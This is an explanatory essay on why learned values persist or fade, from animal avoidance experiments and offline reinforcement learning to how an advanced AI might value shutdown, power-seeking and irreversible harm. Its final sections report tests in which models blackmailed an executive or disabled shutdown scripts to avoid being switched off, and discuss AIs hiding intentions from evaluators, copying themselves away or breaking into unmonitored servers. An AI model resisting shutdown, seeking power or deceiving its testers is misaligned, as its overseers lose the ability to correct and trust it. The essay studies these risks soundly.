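The age at which the concept of death appears does not settle whether the fear of death is innate, because unlearned traits such as beards can also appear late. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who based their shard theory of human values largely on Byrnes's picture of the brain, argue that an abstract fear of death has to be learned. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller disagrees.

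Turner argues that the genome cannot locate the concept of death in the brain, any more than it can locate the concept of debt, and so cannot attach fear to it. He accepts that evolution has made people afraid in situations where they are likely to die, but doubts that it could build a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death. A supporter of his position contrasts this fear with the blink reflex, which babies are born with although it is no use to them in the womb. They are not born with an abstract fear of dying or a desire for banknotes.

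Miller replies that evolution never needs to find a concept in an adult brain. Genetic variants build slightly different animals, and the variants whose carriers survive become more common. He regards Turner's argument as a failure of imagination, because genes also build hands and immune systems in ways nobody can fully explain. He adds that evolution has built defences against death into bodies as well as brains, such as the extra eyes that detect predators behind jumping spiders and the eyes on the sides of many prey animals' heads.

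Turner answers by imagining a dangerous undercurrent that frogs cannot sense directly, although an experienced frog can work out where such currents are. Evolution might be unable to make frogs fear the current itself, but it could still make them avoid some visible feature of the water that usually accompanies it. Biologists would see a well-adapted frog and never notice the fear that evolution had failed to produce. We would therefore expect the many defences Miller lists whether or not the genome can encode an abstract fear.

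Some of the disagreement comes from using "fear of death" for two things. Miller means the reactions that keep an animal alive, and Turner means dread of an idea. There is good evidence that the genome influences those survival reactions. Cook and Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-reared monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed frightened of various objects. The observers learned to fear toy snakes and a toy crocodile, but not flowers or a toy rabbit. Their genome apparently made a fear of snakes easy to learn, but did not produce it without experience. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) describe the corresponding theory about people, which rests mainly on the finding that learned fears of snakes and angry faces outlast learned fears of harmless things.

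The dread of death as an idea seems more likely to be learned than specified by the genome. Nobody has proposed a specific way for the genome to locate the concept of death, and the fear could grow from many innate reactions, including those to pain, heights, suffocation and separation from parents. But no experiment rules out a more direct contribution from the genome. Studying people born unable to feel pain could help test the learned account. If the fear grows partly out of pain, they should dread death less than other people do, though they would still have other reasons to dread it.

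### Selection as a check across generations

Natural selection has tested the innate part, whatever form it takes. An animal can't learn from its own death, but a population's genes change according to which members die young. Selection acts in this way on the reward function and the innate reactions, which then train the values of animals that have never been in danger.

Suppose one genetic variant makes its carriers careless near cliffs, so that they leave 1 per cent fewer surviving offspring than everyone else. In a simple model, the ratio of careless to careful members of the population is multiplied by 0.99 in each generation. After n generations it is

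R(n) = R(0) × 0.99ⁿ

and it halves in about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years for people. If carelessness costs only 1 in 10,000 offspring, halving takes about 6,900 generations, or over 170,000 years.

Some families have more children than others for reasons unrelated to any particular gene. In a breeding population of N individuals, this random drift outweighs selection when a gene reduces reproduction by a fraction much smaller than 1/(2N). Geneticists often put the effective size of the ancestral human population at about 10,000, which gives a threshold of 1 in 20,000. Pooling deaths across generations makes rare outcomes easier to learn about, but selection could still have done little about a danger that reduced careless people's reproduction by less than that, even if the danger lasted for the whole of human prehistory.

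Selection also depends on how many surviving descendants an animal leaves, not on how bad death is for the animal that dies. The male redback spider often somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating, and males that get eaten tend to fertilise more eggs, so selection can favour behaviour that kills the male. For the same reason, selection does almost nothing to protect people from dangers that kill them after they have finished raising children and helping with grandchildren.

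Natural selection depends on differences between those who survive and those who die. If a disease kills careless people and spares careful ones, the next generation will be more careful. But a disaster that kills every member of a species favors no variant over another, because none leaves descendants. Human genes have been shaped by countless individual deaths but never by human extinction, since everyone alive descends from ancestors whose species did not die out.

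## Evidence on whether uncorrected errors last

A learned fear that no longer fits the world could disappear in an afternoon, whereas selection needs many generations to remove an inherited one. Researchers disagree about how often learned fears disappear this quickly. Byrnes expects reward to correct a continual learner soon after it does something new, except when an action is irreversible or the learner deliberately avoids the experience. Learning theorists expect a learner to keep any error that its own behaviour prevents it from discovering. Experimenters can test these predictions by teaching an animal, a person or a program that something is dangerous, removing the danger, and waiting to see whether the learner still avoids it.

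### Animals that kept avoiding

In 1953, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to avoid an electric shock by jumping over a barrier at a warning signal. The researchers then switched the shock off but kept giving the signal. According to the review *Avoidance learning*, the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped.

The continued jumping was hard to explain with the psychologist Mowrer's two-factor theory, which held that fear of the signal motivates the jump. Repeating the signal without the shock normally weakens fear, so the jumping should have stopped too.

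A learner that stores a separate value for each action would behave like the dogs. Suppose a dog values staying put at −10 and jumping at −1, because jumping takes effort. It jumps and gets −1, as expected. Staying put would now bring 0 because the shocks have stopped, but the dog never stays, so its value for staying remains at −10. Its experience is the same whether or not the jump prevents a shock.

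Most rats learn that shocks have stopped because they don't avoid them consistently. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* compares ordinary laboratory rats with Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain that researchers use to study anxiety. Both groups learned to press a lever during a warning signal to avoid a shock. Once the shocks stopped, the ordinary rats soon responded more slowly, while the Wistar-Kyoto rats kept pressing during the warning for several sessions.

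A small difference in how consistently a rat responds to warnings can have a large effect on whether it learns that the shock has gone. Suppose one rat misses 1 warning in 10 and another misses 1 in 1,000. Over the first 50 warnings after the shock has gone, the first rat is almost certain to miss at least one and discover that no shock follows. The second has a 95 per cent chance of missing none, in which case it has no chance to make that discovery.

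However, *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability*, a review of this research, describes persistent avoidance that a lack of evidence cannot explain. Some Wistar-Kyoto rats pressed the lever less by the end of a session without shocks, but pressed it to avoid a shock on the first trial of the next session, so what they had learned did not fully carry over. Housing them in pairs, which reduces their anxiety, helped them learn faster within a session but did not eliminate that first press.

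The length of training may matter too. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned over either 8 or 20 days to step onto a platform when a tone warned of a shock. The researchers then blocked the platform with a barrier and played the tone without shocks for four days. Both groups froze equally at first, but by the fourth day the rats with 20 days of training were still freezing more. The researchers suspect that losing the platform made these rats generally anxious. If so, the test of their fear was itself distressing, as it is when a trapped prior causes panic.

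*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports a different result after only two days of training. Each rat that could avoid the shock had a partner that could not, and the partner received a shock only when the first rat did. This design makes long training difficult, because once the first rat avoids every shock, its partner hears the tone without being shocked and starts to lose its fear before the test begins. Both studies may therefore be right for the amount of training each used.

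### Safety behaviour and exposure therapy

People can hide a change from themselves in the same way. In *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009), Lovibond and colleagues taught volunteers that a signal came before an electric shock and that a particular response would prevent it. They then stopped the shocks. Volunteers stayed afraid if they could still make the response, and they went on expecting a shock after the signal. The researchers compare this to the precautions, called safety behaviours, that anxious patients take during treatment.

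When a volunteer responds to the signal and gets no shock, either her response prevented it or the shock is no longer connected. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is still connected, and believes that a connected shock always follows the signal unless she responds. If she responds, she expects no shock either way, so her estimate stays at 90 per cent however many times she repeats the test. If she does nothing and no shock comes, her estimate falls to zero at once.

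Partial protection falls between these cases. If her response only halves the chance of a shock, one safe trial lowers her estimate from 90 to 82 per cent, and five lower it to 22 per cent. We would therefore expect complete protection to best preserve a false fear. *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* compared people whose precaution ruled out the threat, people whose precaution only reduced it, and people who took none. In both experiments, precautions that ruled out the threat prevented people from learning that it had gone.

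In exposure therapy, patients test their fears by repeatedly facing what they fear, and the harm they expect does not come. A patient with panic disorder who sits down whenever she feels dizzy never learns that dizziness will not make her faint, so her therapist might ask her to stay standing. Clinical trials have found that exposure reduces anxiety, including in patients who have had their fears for years, which suggests that long-held fears can still be corrected.

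The correction is often incomplete. Many patients do not recover fully, and relapse is common. Laboratory volunteers whose fear has faded while a protective button was unavailable tend to press it again when it returns, so they stop seeing what happens without it.

Therapists don't need to ban every precaution, either. The review *Safety behaviour* (2008) describes experiments in which people lost their fear more easily when they had safety gear or a way to escape, and argues that careful use of such aids can help early in treatment. This fits the example of partial protection. Someone who will approach a spider only in thick gloves can still see that it doesn't attack her, and without the gloves she might never get close enough to find out.

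Exposure therapy works on false fears because the feared thing is safe to encounter. A therapist cannot use it on an overconfident motorcyclist, because the experience that would correct him might kill him. The success of exposure therapy is therefore evidence only about exaggerated fears of harmless things.

### The beans nobody ate

Fears of shocks and spiders involve strong emotions and innate reactions. *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) tested whether errors also last without them, using a computer game called BeanFest. Players had to survive in a world containing only beans, which differed in shape and number of speckles. They started with 100 units of energy and lost one every turn. Eating a good bean added 10 units, and eating a bad one removed 10. Players who left a bean alone did not find out whether it was good or bad.

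The first experiment involved 88 students, who earned five cents for each unit of energy they had left at the end. They saw 36 beans three times each. No simple rule, such as "round beans are good", separated good beans from bad ones, so the students had to learn which combinations of shape and speckles were good. Afterwards, they judged a set of beans as good or bad without feedback.

The students judged 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly, but only 61 per cent of the good ones. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent. During the game, they ate fewer and fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. The hot stove effect would produce this pattern, because students who wrongly left a bean alone never learned that it was good.

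Missing feedback explains the students' results better than the possibility that they remembered losses better than gains. Fazio and colleagues tried several ways of getting people to eat more beans, but the difference disappeared only when they told players the value of every bean, including those they had not eaten. Better memory for losses would have produced the difference even with this extra information. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues used a small neural network to explore the general idea that mistaken negative beliefs should remain uncorrected for longer than mistaken positive ones.

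Mistakes could also spread to similar beans. Half the beans in the final test were new to the students. When a new bean was more like a known bad bean than a known good one, the students judged it bad about seven times in ten. Across the experiments, resemblance to a bad bean influenced judgements more than resemblance to a good one. Someone who wrongly avoids one kind of bean may therefore start to avoid similar kinds, and lose the chance to correct those judgements too.

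In the bean game, the researchers knew the true value of every bean, whereas nobody knows the true value of most things people hold attitudes about. They could also supply the missing feedback and see what changed. But players saw each bean only three times, so the game is not evidence of whether such errors last for years.

### Values learned from fixed records

Developers sometimes use offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent entirely on recorded experience, such as logs of a robot's past runs, because letting it experiment would be slow or dangerous. The agent cannot try actions during training, so it can keep overestimating their value as easily as underestimating it.

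Many such agents learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. A common rule moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the last term is the highest value the agent gives to any action in the next state, s′. Suppose the records come from careful drivers who always braked at a certain junction, which was worth 5. Nobody ever swerved there. The neural network still produces a value for swerving, based on what it has learned about other situations, and this value happens to be 8 when the truth is −50. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the agent values the approach to the junction at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 instead of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

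An agent practising in a simulator that wrongly valued swerving at 8 would swerve, crash and lower that value, but an agent that learns only from records has no data to correct it. Choosing the action with the highest value makes the problem worse, because it selects the untried action that the network overrates most. If ten untried actions are all worth 5 and the network's estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will average about 8.

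The error can also grow. Suppose a recorded action leads back to the same state without reward, so its true value is zero. The agent values an unrecorded action in that state 1.2 times as highly as the recorded one, because the network treats them as similar. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of training multiplies the value of the recorded action by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. An initial error of 1 reaches about 47 after 50 rounds. Discounting steadily shrank the error in the loops discussed earlier, but here the network's generalisation raises it by more than discounting lowers it.

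Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem extrapolation error in 2019. They trained two copies of the same algorithm to control a simulated hopping robot. One copy chose the robot's actions, and both learned from the same data. The copy that never acted performed far worse. Since the algorithm and the data were the same, the difference came from which copy chose the actions. When the active copy overrated a movement, it tried that movement and the result went into the data, but the data might never include a movement that the passive copy overrated.

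Their solution was to let the agent choose only actions similar to those in the records. Later methods instead lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Either approach can stop values from inflating, but the agent still doesn't learn what the missing actions are worth. If swerving had been the best choice at the junction, a cautious agent trained on these records would still avoid it.

Learning values from fixed records remains difficult, partly because the values can be too low as well as too high. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms whose recorded attempts often end because time ran out. The records do not distinguish an arm that would never have finished from one that needed another ten seconds. If the learner treats both as failures, it underrates the states they passed through.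 Some developers avoid bootstrapping altogether. Wang and colleagues describe the robot-control model π\*0.6 as learning instead to predict how whole recorded runs turned out.

Their own method uses successful runs to help score runs that timed out. It scores each state from 1, for no known route to success, down to −1, for a finished task. A state k steps before success scores 1 − 2γᵏ, so with γ = 0.99 a state 20 steps away scores −0.64. If a timed-out run passed through a similar state, that state gets nearly the same score, and the scores of the states before it improve too. On two simulated tasks and a real cloth-folding task, the method tracked progress better than standard TD or Monte Carlo learning. However, a timed-out run that never resembles a successful one keeps the worst score throughout, and no one can tell from the records whether the robot needed more time.

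### Dangers that agents forget

A learner can also lose a correct value. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a game simple enough to solve on paper. A player on a hill that slopes up to the right takes one small step left or right each turn. Higher positions bring more reward, but a player who goes too far falls off and the episode ends.

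A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate action values and learns from a store of past experience, soon learned to stay near the top without falling. As training continued, it began always moving right and fell again, and this happened periodically for as long as it kept learning.

The network forgot because its success at avoiding the edge let new experience gradually replace the falls in its memory. Keeping every experience only slows this down. If an agent falls 100 times in its first 100,000 steps and never again, falls make up 1 in 1,000 of its memories at that point, but 1 in 100,000 after ten million steps. Training on everything else then shifts the network's values near the edge. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help once the network has stopped training on falls. An agent that stores its values in a table doesn't have this problem, because updating one entry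 leaves the others unchanged.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, trained to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. Half of its training examples always come from a permanent store of such states, however rare they become. Its output, F, is a probability between 0 and 1, and the agent's values now move towards

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. With the researchers' choice of λ = 40, a 50 per cent warning costs the agent 20, when standing on the hill earns at most 1 per turn. Every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 episodes. Simply showing the ordinary network more of its past catastrophes had not helped.

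When the researchers had an agent balance a pole on a cart, a fear that began five steps before disaster sometimes came too late, so they extended it to twenty. They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, the fear reduces the agent's average reward by at most λε. The method did less well in the video game *Seaquest*, where the fearful agent scored more points but lost lives about as often as the ordinary one. The agent also has to experience some catastrophes before it can learn to fear them, so the method only helps it retain that lesson.

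In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found forgetting in the game *Pong*, where they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. An agent never completely stopped doing this, even when the penalty was larger than anything it could win in an episode. To find out why, they took an agent that had mastered the game while an automatic safeguard blocked its catastrophic moves, and counted how often it still attempted them. They tested it with learning on and off, and with and without randomness in its choices.

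| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| On | Partly random | 12 |
| On | Always the top-rated action | 79 |
| Off | Partly random | 3 |
| Off | Always the top-rated action | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices stopped its attempts at catastrophic moves only when learning was also turned off, which preserved what the agent knew about the danger. The attempts were therefore not just random slips. With learning on, the agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic move ranged from one in a billion to 30 per cent, even after it had mastered the game.

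A more direct solution is a permanent list of forbidden actions. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), an agent records each catastrophic action with the state in which it took it, and is never allowed to repeat that combination. Several agents can share the list, so one agent's accident protects the rest. In a simple simulated world, agents with the list had fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than agents trained with other methods.

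This only works if the agent can tell which action was to blame. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a step that makes disaster unavoidable but reaches the disaster many steps later. Blocking the last step would be useless, so the agent needs someone to identify the earlier step. If an investigator blames the wrong action, the mistake would also be permanent, because no agent using the shared list would try that action again and discover that it was safe.

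### Half a million restarts

Chen's learning agent learned values that correlated closely with the calculated ones. It did not forget the catastrophe or stay away from it for long. It trained for 500,000 episodes, each of which started at a random distance of up to 1,000 units from the catastrophe and ended if the agent reached it. The agent started about 500 times from each distance, including those at the very edge, so it did not need to survive a long journey to learn about them.

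Other features of the training also helped. On half of its steps, the agent had to choose at random between the safe action and the gamble, so it kept trying options that it rated badly. It started with optimistic values, which gave it a reason to try everything. It also stored its values in a table, which kept it from forgetting them. Chen did not remove these features one at a time to see which mattered. But the dogs had no forced trials, Lipton's network had no table, and animals cannot restart after they die.

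A high correlation is possible even when individual values are inaccurate, because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. An agent whose values were all exactly half the true ones would have a correlation of 1.00. The result shows that the agent learned how the danger varied between situations, including where it should play safe and where it should gamble.

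### Which errors last, fade and grow

Whether an error lasts depends largely on whether the agent acts on it and what happens when it does. The hot stove pattern, in which false fears persist but false hopes get corrected, does not hold when the agent learns from fixed records or when the outcome is fatal.

| The agent's value is | It can try the option and survive | It learns from records without the option | The option is fatal |
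|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Fades after some tries | Lasts, and may grow | Lasts until the agent acts on it |
| Too low | Lasts while the agent stays away | Lasts | Lasts, but does little harm |

The experiments with dogs, volunteers and beans support the first column, and the work on extrapolation error supports the second. The third rests on reasoning, because nobody can retest an animal after its mistake has killed it. Byrnes is therefore right about false hopes when an agent can act on them and survive. The learning theorists are right about most of the rest, although exposure therapy shows that an error can last for years and still be corrected once someone arranges the missing check.

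The table leaves out the risk of forgetting, which can affect values that were correct to begin with. Developers might teach a neural-network agent about a fatal danger in simulation, then let it keep learning in the real world, where it avoids the danger. The better the agent avoids the danger, the less new experience it gets that would maintain the learned value. Lipton's agent fell off the hill, relearned to avoid falling, and then repeated the cycle. In the real world, the first such mistake could be fatal, so the developers would have to keep retraining the agent on the simulated danger or keep a separate record of it that new learning cannot change.

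## What an advanced AI would value in a high-stakes situation it has never met

Developers can retrain an agent on a simulated danger only if the simulation is convincing. For an advanced AI, three outcomes matter a great deal and cannot safely occur for real in training: its own permanent shutdown, a genuine chance to seize power, and an irreversible change to the world. How an AI behaved when it faced one of them would depend on what it had learned in other situations.

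### Which AI systems the account fits

Bootstrapped errors in value matter most for an agent that uses a learned value function to choose plans and keeps updating that function as it acts. DreamerV3 works this way during training, and a brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects would do so throughout its working life. David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted in a 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees but thinks the chapter's plan for controlling such agents would fail.

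Language models fit this description less well. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished response. The critic is a value function and can learn by bootstrapping.

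Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no critic. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

Open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that critics are hard to train reliably, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics can tell one response from another but fail to track how the prospects change during a single response. The leading AI companies publish little about their training, so some of them may still use critics.

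Developers may also return to using critics as AI systems take on longer tasks. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO, which trains a critic, generally did better than GRPO, which doesn't, when each update used few attempts. GRPO usually caught up when each update used many, but it needed more attempts to catch up on longer tasks.

Using critics again would introduce some bootstrapping. The PPO variants in these experiments mixed the real final score with the critic's guesses. The real score's weight in the training signal for the first step of a long task could be less than 0.005 per cent in the variant that relied most on guesses, and was about half in the variant that relied on them least. With enough attempts per update, GRPO often outperformed the first variant but only matched the second. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) avoid bootstrapping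 by training their critic on final scores alone. An inaccurate critic then makes learning noisier, but does not push it in the wrong direction on average.

A released language model normally responds without consulting a critic, even if one was used in training, so the concern is how its trained behaviour generalizes. If no response in a group attempts a certain act, GRPO has no bad score to discourage it, and if every response gets the same score, the scores produce no update. A model that has never had the chance to seize power has therefore had no direct training in refusing it.

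### From safe situations to dangerous ones

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He defines a dangerous input as a situation in which an AI has an option with a non-trivial chance of causing humans to lose control. Developers can test an AI in safe situations as often as they like, but they can't retrain it and try again after it has taken over. Its good behaviour therefore has to carry over to the first dangerous situation it meets, and then to each new kind of dangerous situation after that.

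In a talk on the essay, Carlsmith said that a situation can be safe because the AI is too weak to take over, or because a strong AI lacks the means. He wants developers to increase an AI's abilities while it is still confined, test it thoroughly, and only then give it more freedom. If they increased its abilities and freedom at the same time, they would be trusting an AI in an untested position without having studied it first.

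Carlsmith thinks first-time success is possible. We can be confident that a good friend would not shoot us, even if the friend has never held a gun, and astronauts landed on the moon at the first attempt. But he thinks AI is harder in several ways. Developers may be unable to judge the work of a superhuman system, or may see that it is misbehaving and fail to fix it. They also can't observe how it would act if somebody invented a new technology. He worries most that an AI, unlike a nuclear reactor, might try to mislead its inspectors by behaving well in tests in order to gain freedom later.

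In a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He accepts that weaker systems can teach researchers a great deal, and thinks that with unlimited retries they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound. But people could not learn from a takeover that killed them all, and he expects some of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

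In his discussion with Byrnes, Demski said this requires a value function whose estimates are good on average and never catastrophically wrong, or only with a very low probability. Suppose an agent is comparing a million plans, and its estimates are off by 1 for all but one of them. The remaining plan would cause a catastrophe worth −1,000,000, but the agent values it at 20. Its average error is only about 2, but if it values every other plan at 10 or less, it will choose the catastrophic one. A search for the best-looking plan tends to find the agent's worst overestimates, as it did for the driving agent that had no records of swerving.

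Demski tried to make the requirement precise by imagining a measure of distance between value functions. The agent's value function would have to be closer to the correct one than any altered version that leads to catastrophe is. He admitted this was only a rough indication of what he meant and did not specify the measure.

Byrnes suggested the easier target of getting only the sign of a catastrophic plan's value right. If the agent does nothing whenever every plan scores below zero, −5 would work as well as −1,000,000. However, the negative score has to apply to the whole plan. If a plan includes a catastrophe scored at −5 and a medical cure scored at 12, the total is 7 and the agent goes ahead. Byrnes therefore imagined a separate alarm that would recognise anything resembling murder, deception or conduct that respectable people avoid. The alarm must catch every case, and the agent must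 not want to disable it.

### Its own permanent shutdown

An AI has plenty of experience with stopping, because episodes end, conversations close, and developers interrupt and restart training. But it has no experience of permanent shutdown, so it has to extrapolate the value it assigns to that outcome from something else.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task, −10 for failing one, and −2 for being switched off overnight, which delays a task. The agent may value permanent shutdown at −2 if it treats shutdown as a long interruption, or at −10 if it treats shutdown as a failure. If it works out that it would lose the rewards from 500 future tasks, the value is −5,000. All three values are consistent with every reward it has received. At −2 the agent would hardly resist shutdown, but at −5,000 it would give up a great deal to stay on.

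The last value is the most accurate forecast of lost reward, but the developers would probably prefer the first, because it underestimates the loss and they want to be able to switch the agent off. Better reasoning by the agent could correct this underestimate. Shielding the first value from change would preserve the underestimate only if the agent's calculations still used that value.

Byrnes describes developers' usual method today as training an agent, seeing what it does, then turning it off and changing something if they don't like the result. This works well until an agent can plan around being switched off, and it could then fail when developers need it most. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch, a capable agent that expects to be switched off might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer.

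In a situation it has never met, a language model may base its behaviour on the text it was trained on. That text includes people's writing about dying, instructions for switching off a computer, and science fiction in which machines fight to stay on. These suggest very different reactions to a shutdown notice, and the wording of the notice may determine which one the model follows.

### A genuine chance to seize power

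An AI that wanted power would try to seize it only if it planned ahead, cared about results that take long enough for power to be useful, and saw the attempt as better than its other options. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing by trying to become president. Human institutions work largely by making misconduct a worse option than behaving well. An employer doesn't depend entirely on an office worker's honesty, because auditors, colleagues and the police also deter theft. An AI that could overpower anyone who tried to punish it would have no such reason to hold back.

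The closest an AI comes to such a situation in training is a small gain in control, such as access to a folder, an administrator's password or more computing power. These gains usually help it finish its work, so it could learn that more control is better. The rewards for finishing that work would not indicate when control becomes dangerous.

An agent that has learned restraint may not show it in a new situation either. Suppose breaking into a server gains an agent 3, but its developers catch it half the time and impose a penalty of 10. On average, breaking in is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the agent learns to leave servers alone. If it finds a server where nobody could catch it, the same weights give breaking in a value of 3. Byrnes argues more generally that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95 per cent of situations won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5 per cent. He thinks most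 people cooperate even then because of their innate social drives, but nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would have the same effect on an AI.

Carlsmith gives an example in which restraint probably would carry over to an untested situation. Developers train an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, although pressing it would help with almost every task. They have never tested the AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. But they can keep fans of several other teams out of training and then test whether the AI leaves the button alone when talking to them. If it does, and it isn't trying to deceive anyone, it will very likely leave the button alone with Dolphins fans too.

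Dolphins fans, as a test case, are much like other fans. A real chance to seize power differs in the way that matters from every situation in which somebody could stop the AI, because nobody could. Developers can't safely hold back a few such chances for testing.

### An irreversible change to the world

Training environments usually reset, so destroying something in them does little lasting harm. Suppose a coding agent gains 3 points for finishing quickly and loses 1 if it wipes a database on the way. The next episode starts with the database restored, so a penalty of 1 may be reasonable in training. If the agent later works in a hospital that has only one copy of its patients' records, its learned weights still favour the quick method.

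The agent may know that the hospital has no backup, but this will change its decision only if it connects "no backup" to something it values. Developers could create that connection by heavily penalising any permanent loss in training, which might teach the agent a general concept of irreversible harm. This would help more with deletions and explosions, which are easy to recognise, than with a change that gradually becomes irreversible, such as a country's growing dependence on a system that nobody can replace, because no single step looks final. Carlsmith notes that developers may also be unable to train an AI on enough tasks that take many months.

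An AI that treated unprecedented actions as dangerous, or asked for help before taking them, would make fewer of these mistakes, but it would first have to notice that an action was unprecedented.

Some irreversible changes would leave people unable to correct the AI. In Silver and Sutton's plan, a user could ask an AI to improve her fitness, and its reward would depend on her heart rate, sleep and number of steps. If she was unhappy with the results, her feedback would adjust the reward function. Byrnes objects that a powerful AI could earn more reward by forcing her to exercise all day and preventing her from switching it off or changing its goal. Her feedback protects her only as long as the AI lets her give it. Any later update to the AI's values would come too late, as it would for an AI that had copied itself out of its developers' control.

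### What near-misses and weaker systems can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful beforehand. He argues that researchers can produce the failures they fear, including deception, in weak systems and test remedies on them. He also expects developers to keep training AIs as they gradually become more capable, so no system would have to keep behaving well through a sudden jump in intelligence. He worries more about institutions, because a company can sell useful products without solving the alignment problem and so may go ahead before it understands what its experiments mean.

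The computer scientist Boaz Barak is even more optimistic about learning from failure. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he expects a long series of models, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more. He argues that a takeover would come as a surprise only if models with bad aims hid them perfectly across generations of models, while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures, so a disaster would come only after they had missed many chances to prevent it.

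This argument depends on how well an AI can hide. Suppose a badly motivated model has 200 occasions on which it might give itself away. If it conceals its aims on 98 per cent of them, its chance of never slipping is about 2 per cent, but at 99.99 per cent that chance rises to 98 per cent. A commenter on Barak's post described the dangerous case, in which AIs learn to hide reliably long before they can take over. Researchers could then study only the models that were too weak to hide, and those models might be a poor guide to the rest.

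*A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to the book Barak was discussing, addresses the same question. It uses the example of a co-worker called Bob, who is tested as mock dictator of a town before becoming the real dictator of a country. The townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there proves little. Barak answered that an AI would get real responsibility in stages, as if Bob became mayor of a town and later governor of a province. Another commenter objected that gradual steps still lead from failures people can learn from to one that nobody survives.

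If an AI serving as mayor abuses its position, its developers have direct evidence of how it uses power, and they would be foolish to ignore it. An AI that governs a province well has passed a harder test than one that has only answered questions about governing. But governing well is weaker evidence than abuse, because an AI with good aims and one waiting for a better opportunity to abuse power would both govern well.

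Today's language models judge many unfamiliar cases sensibly, which is another reason for optimism. However, Byrnes credits this to their imitation of human writing and doesn't expect it of agents that learn mostly from reward. A commenter pointed out that current models still sometimes delete whole codebases and refuse harmless requests, and asked why methods that fail in easy cases should succeed in hard ones. Carlsmith shares some of this concern, but notes that a model that cheats on a task will not necessarily try to take over the world.

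### Tests in simulated emergencies

Researchers can also give a model a fake opportunity to do serious harm. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model managing email for a fictional firm read that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time. The researchers designed these scenarios to leave few good alternatives, so the percentages don't indicate how often a model would behave this way in real use.

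*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes a simpler test, in which a model working through maths problems on a computer learned that a script would shut the computer down before the model had finished. Some models disabled the script despite instructions not to interfere, and in one setup a model did so in 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended heavily on the prompt, including how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. We would expect this if models generalise their behaviour from different kinds of text.

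Failures on these tests are useful because they reveal behaviour that ordinary use might never bring out. A pass is harder to interpret, since the model may have realised it was being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as the more likely test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human participants.

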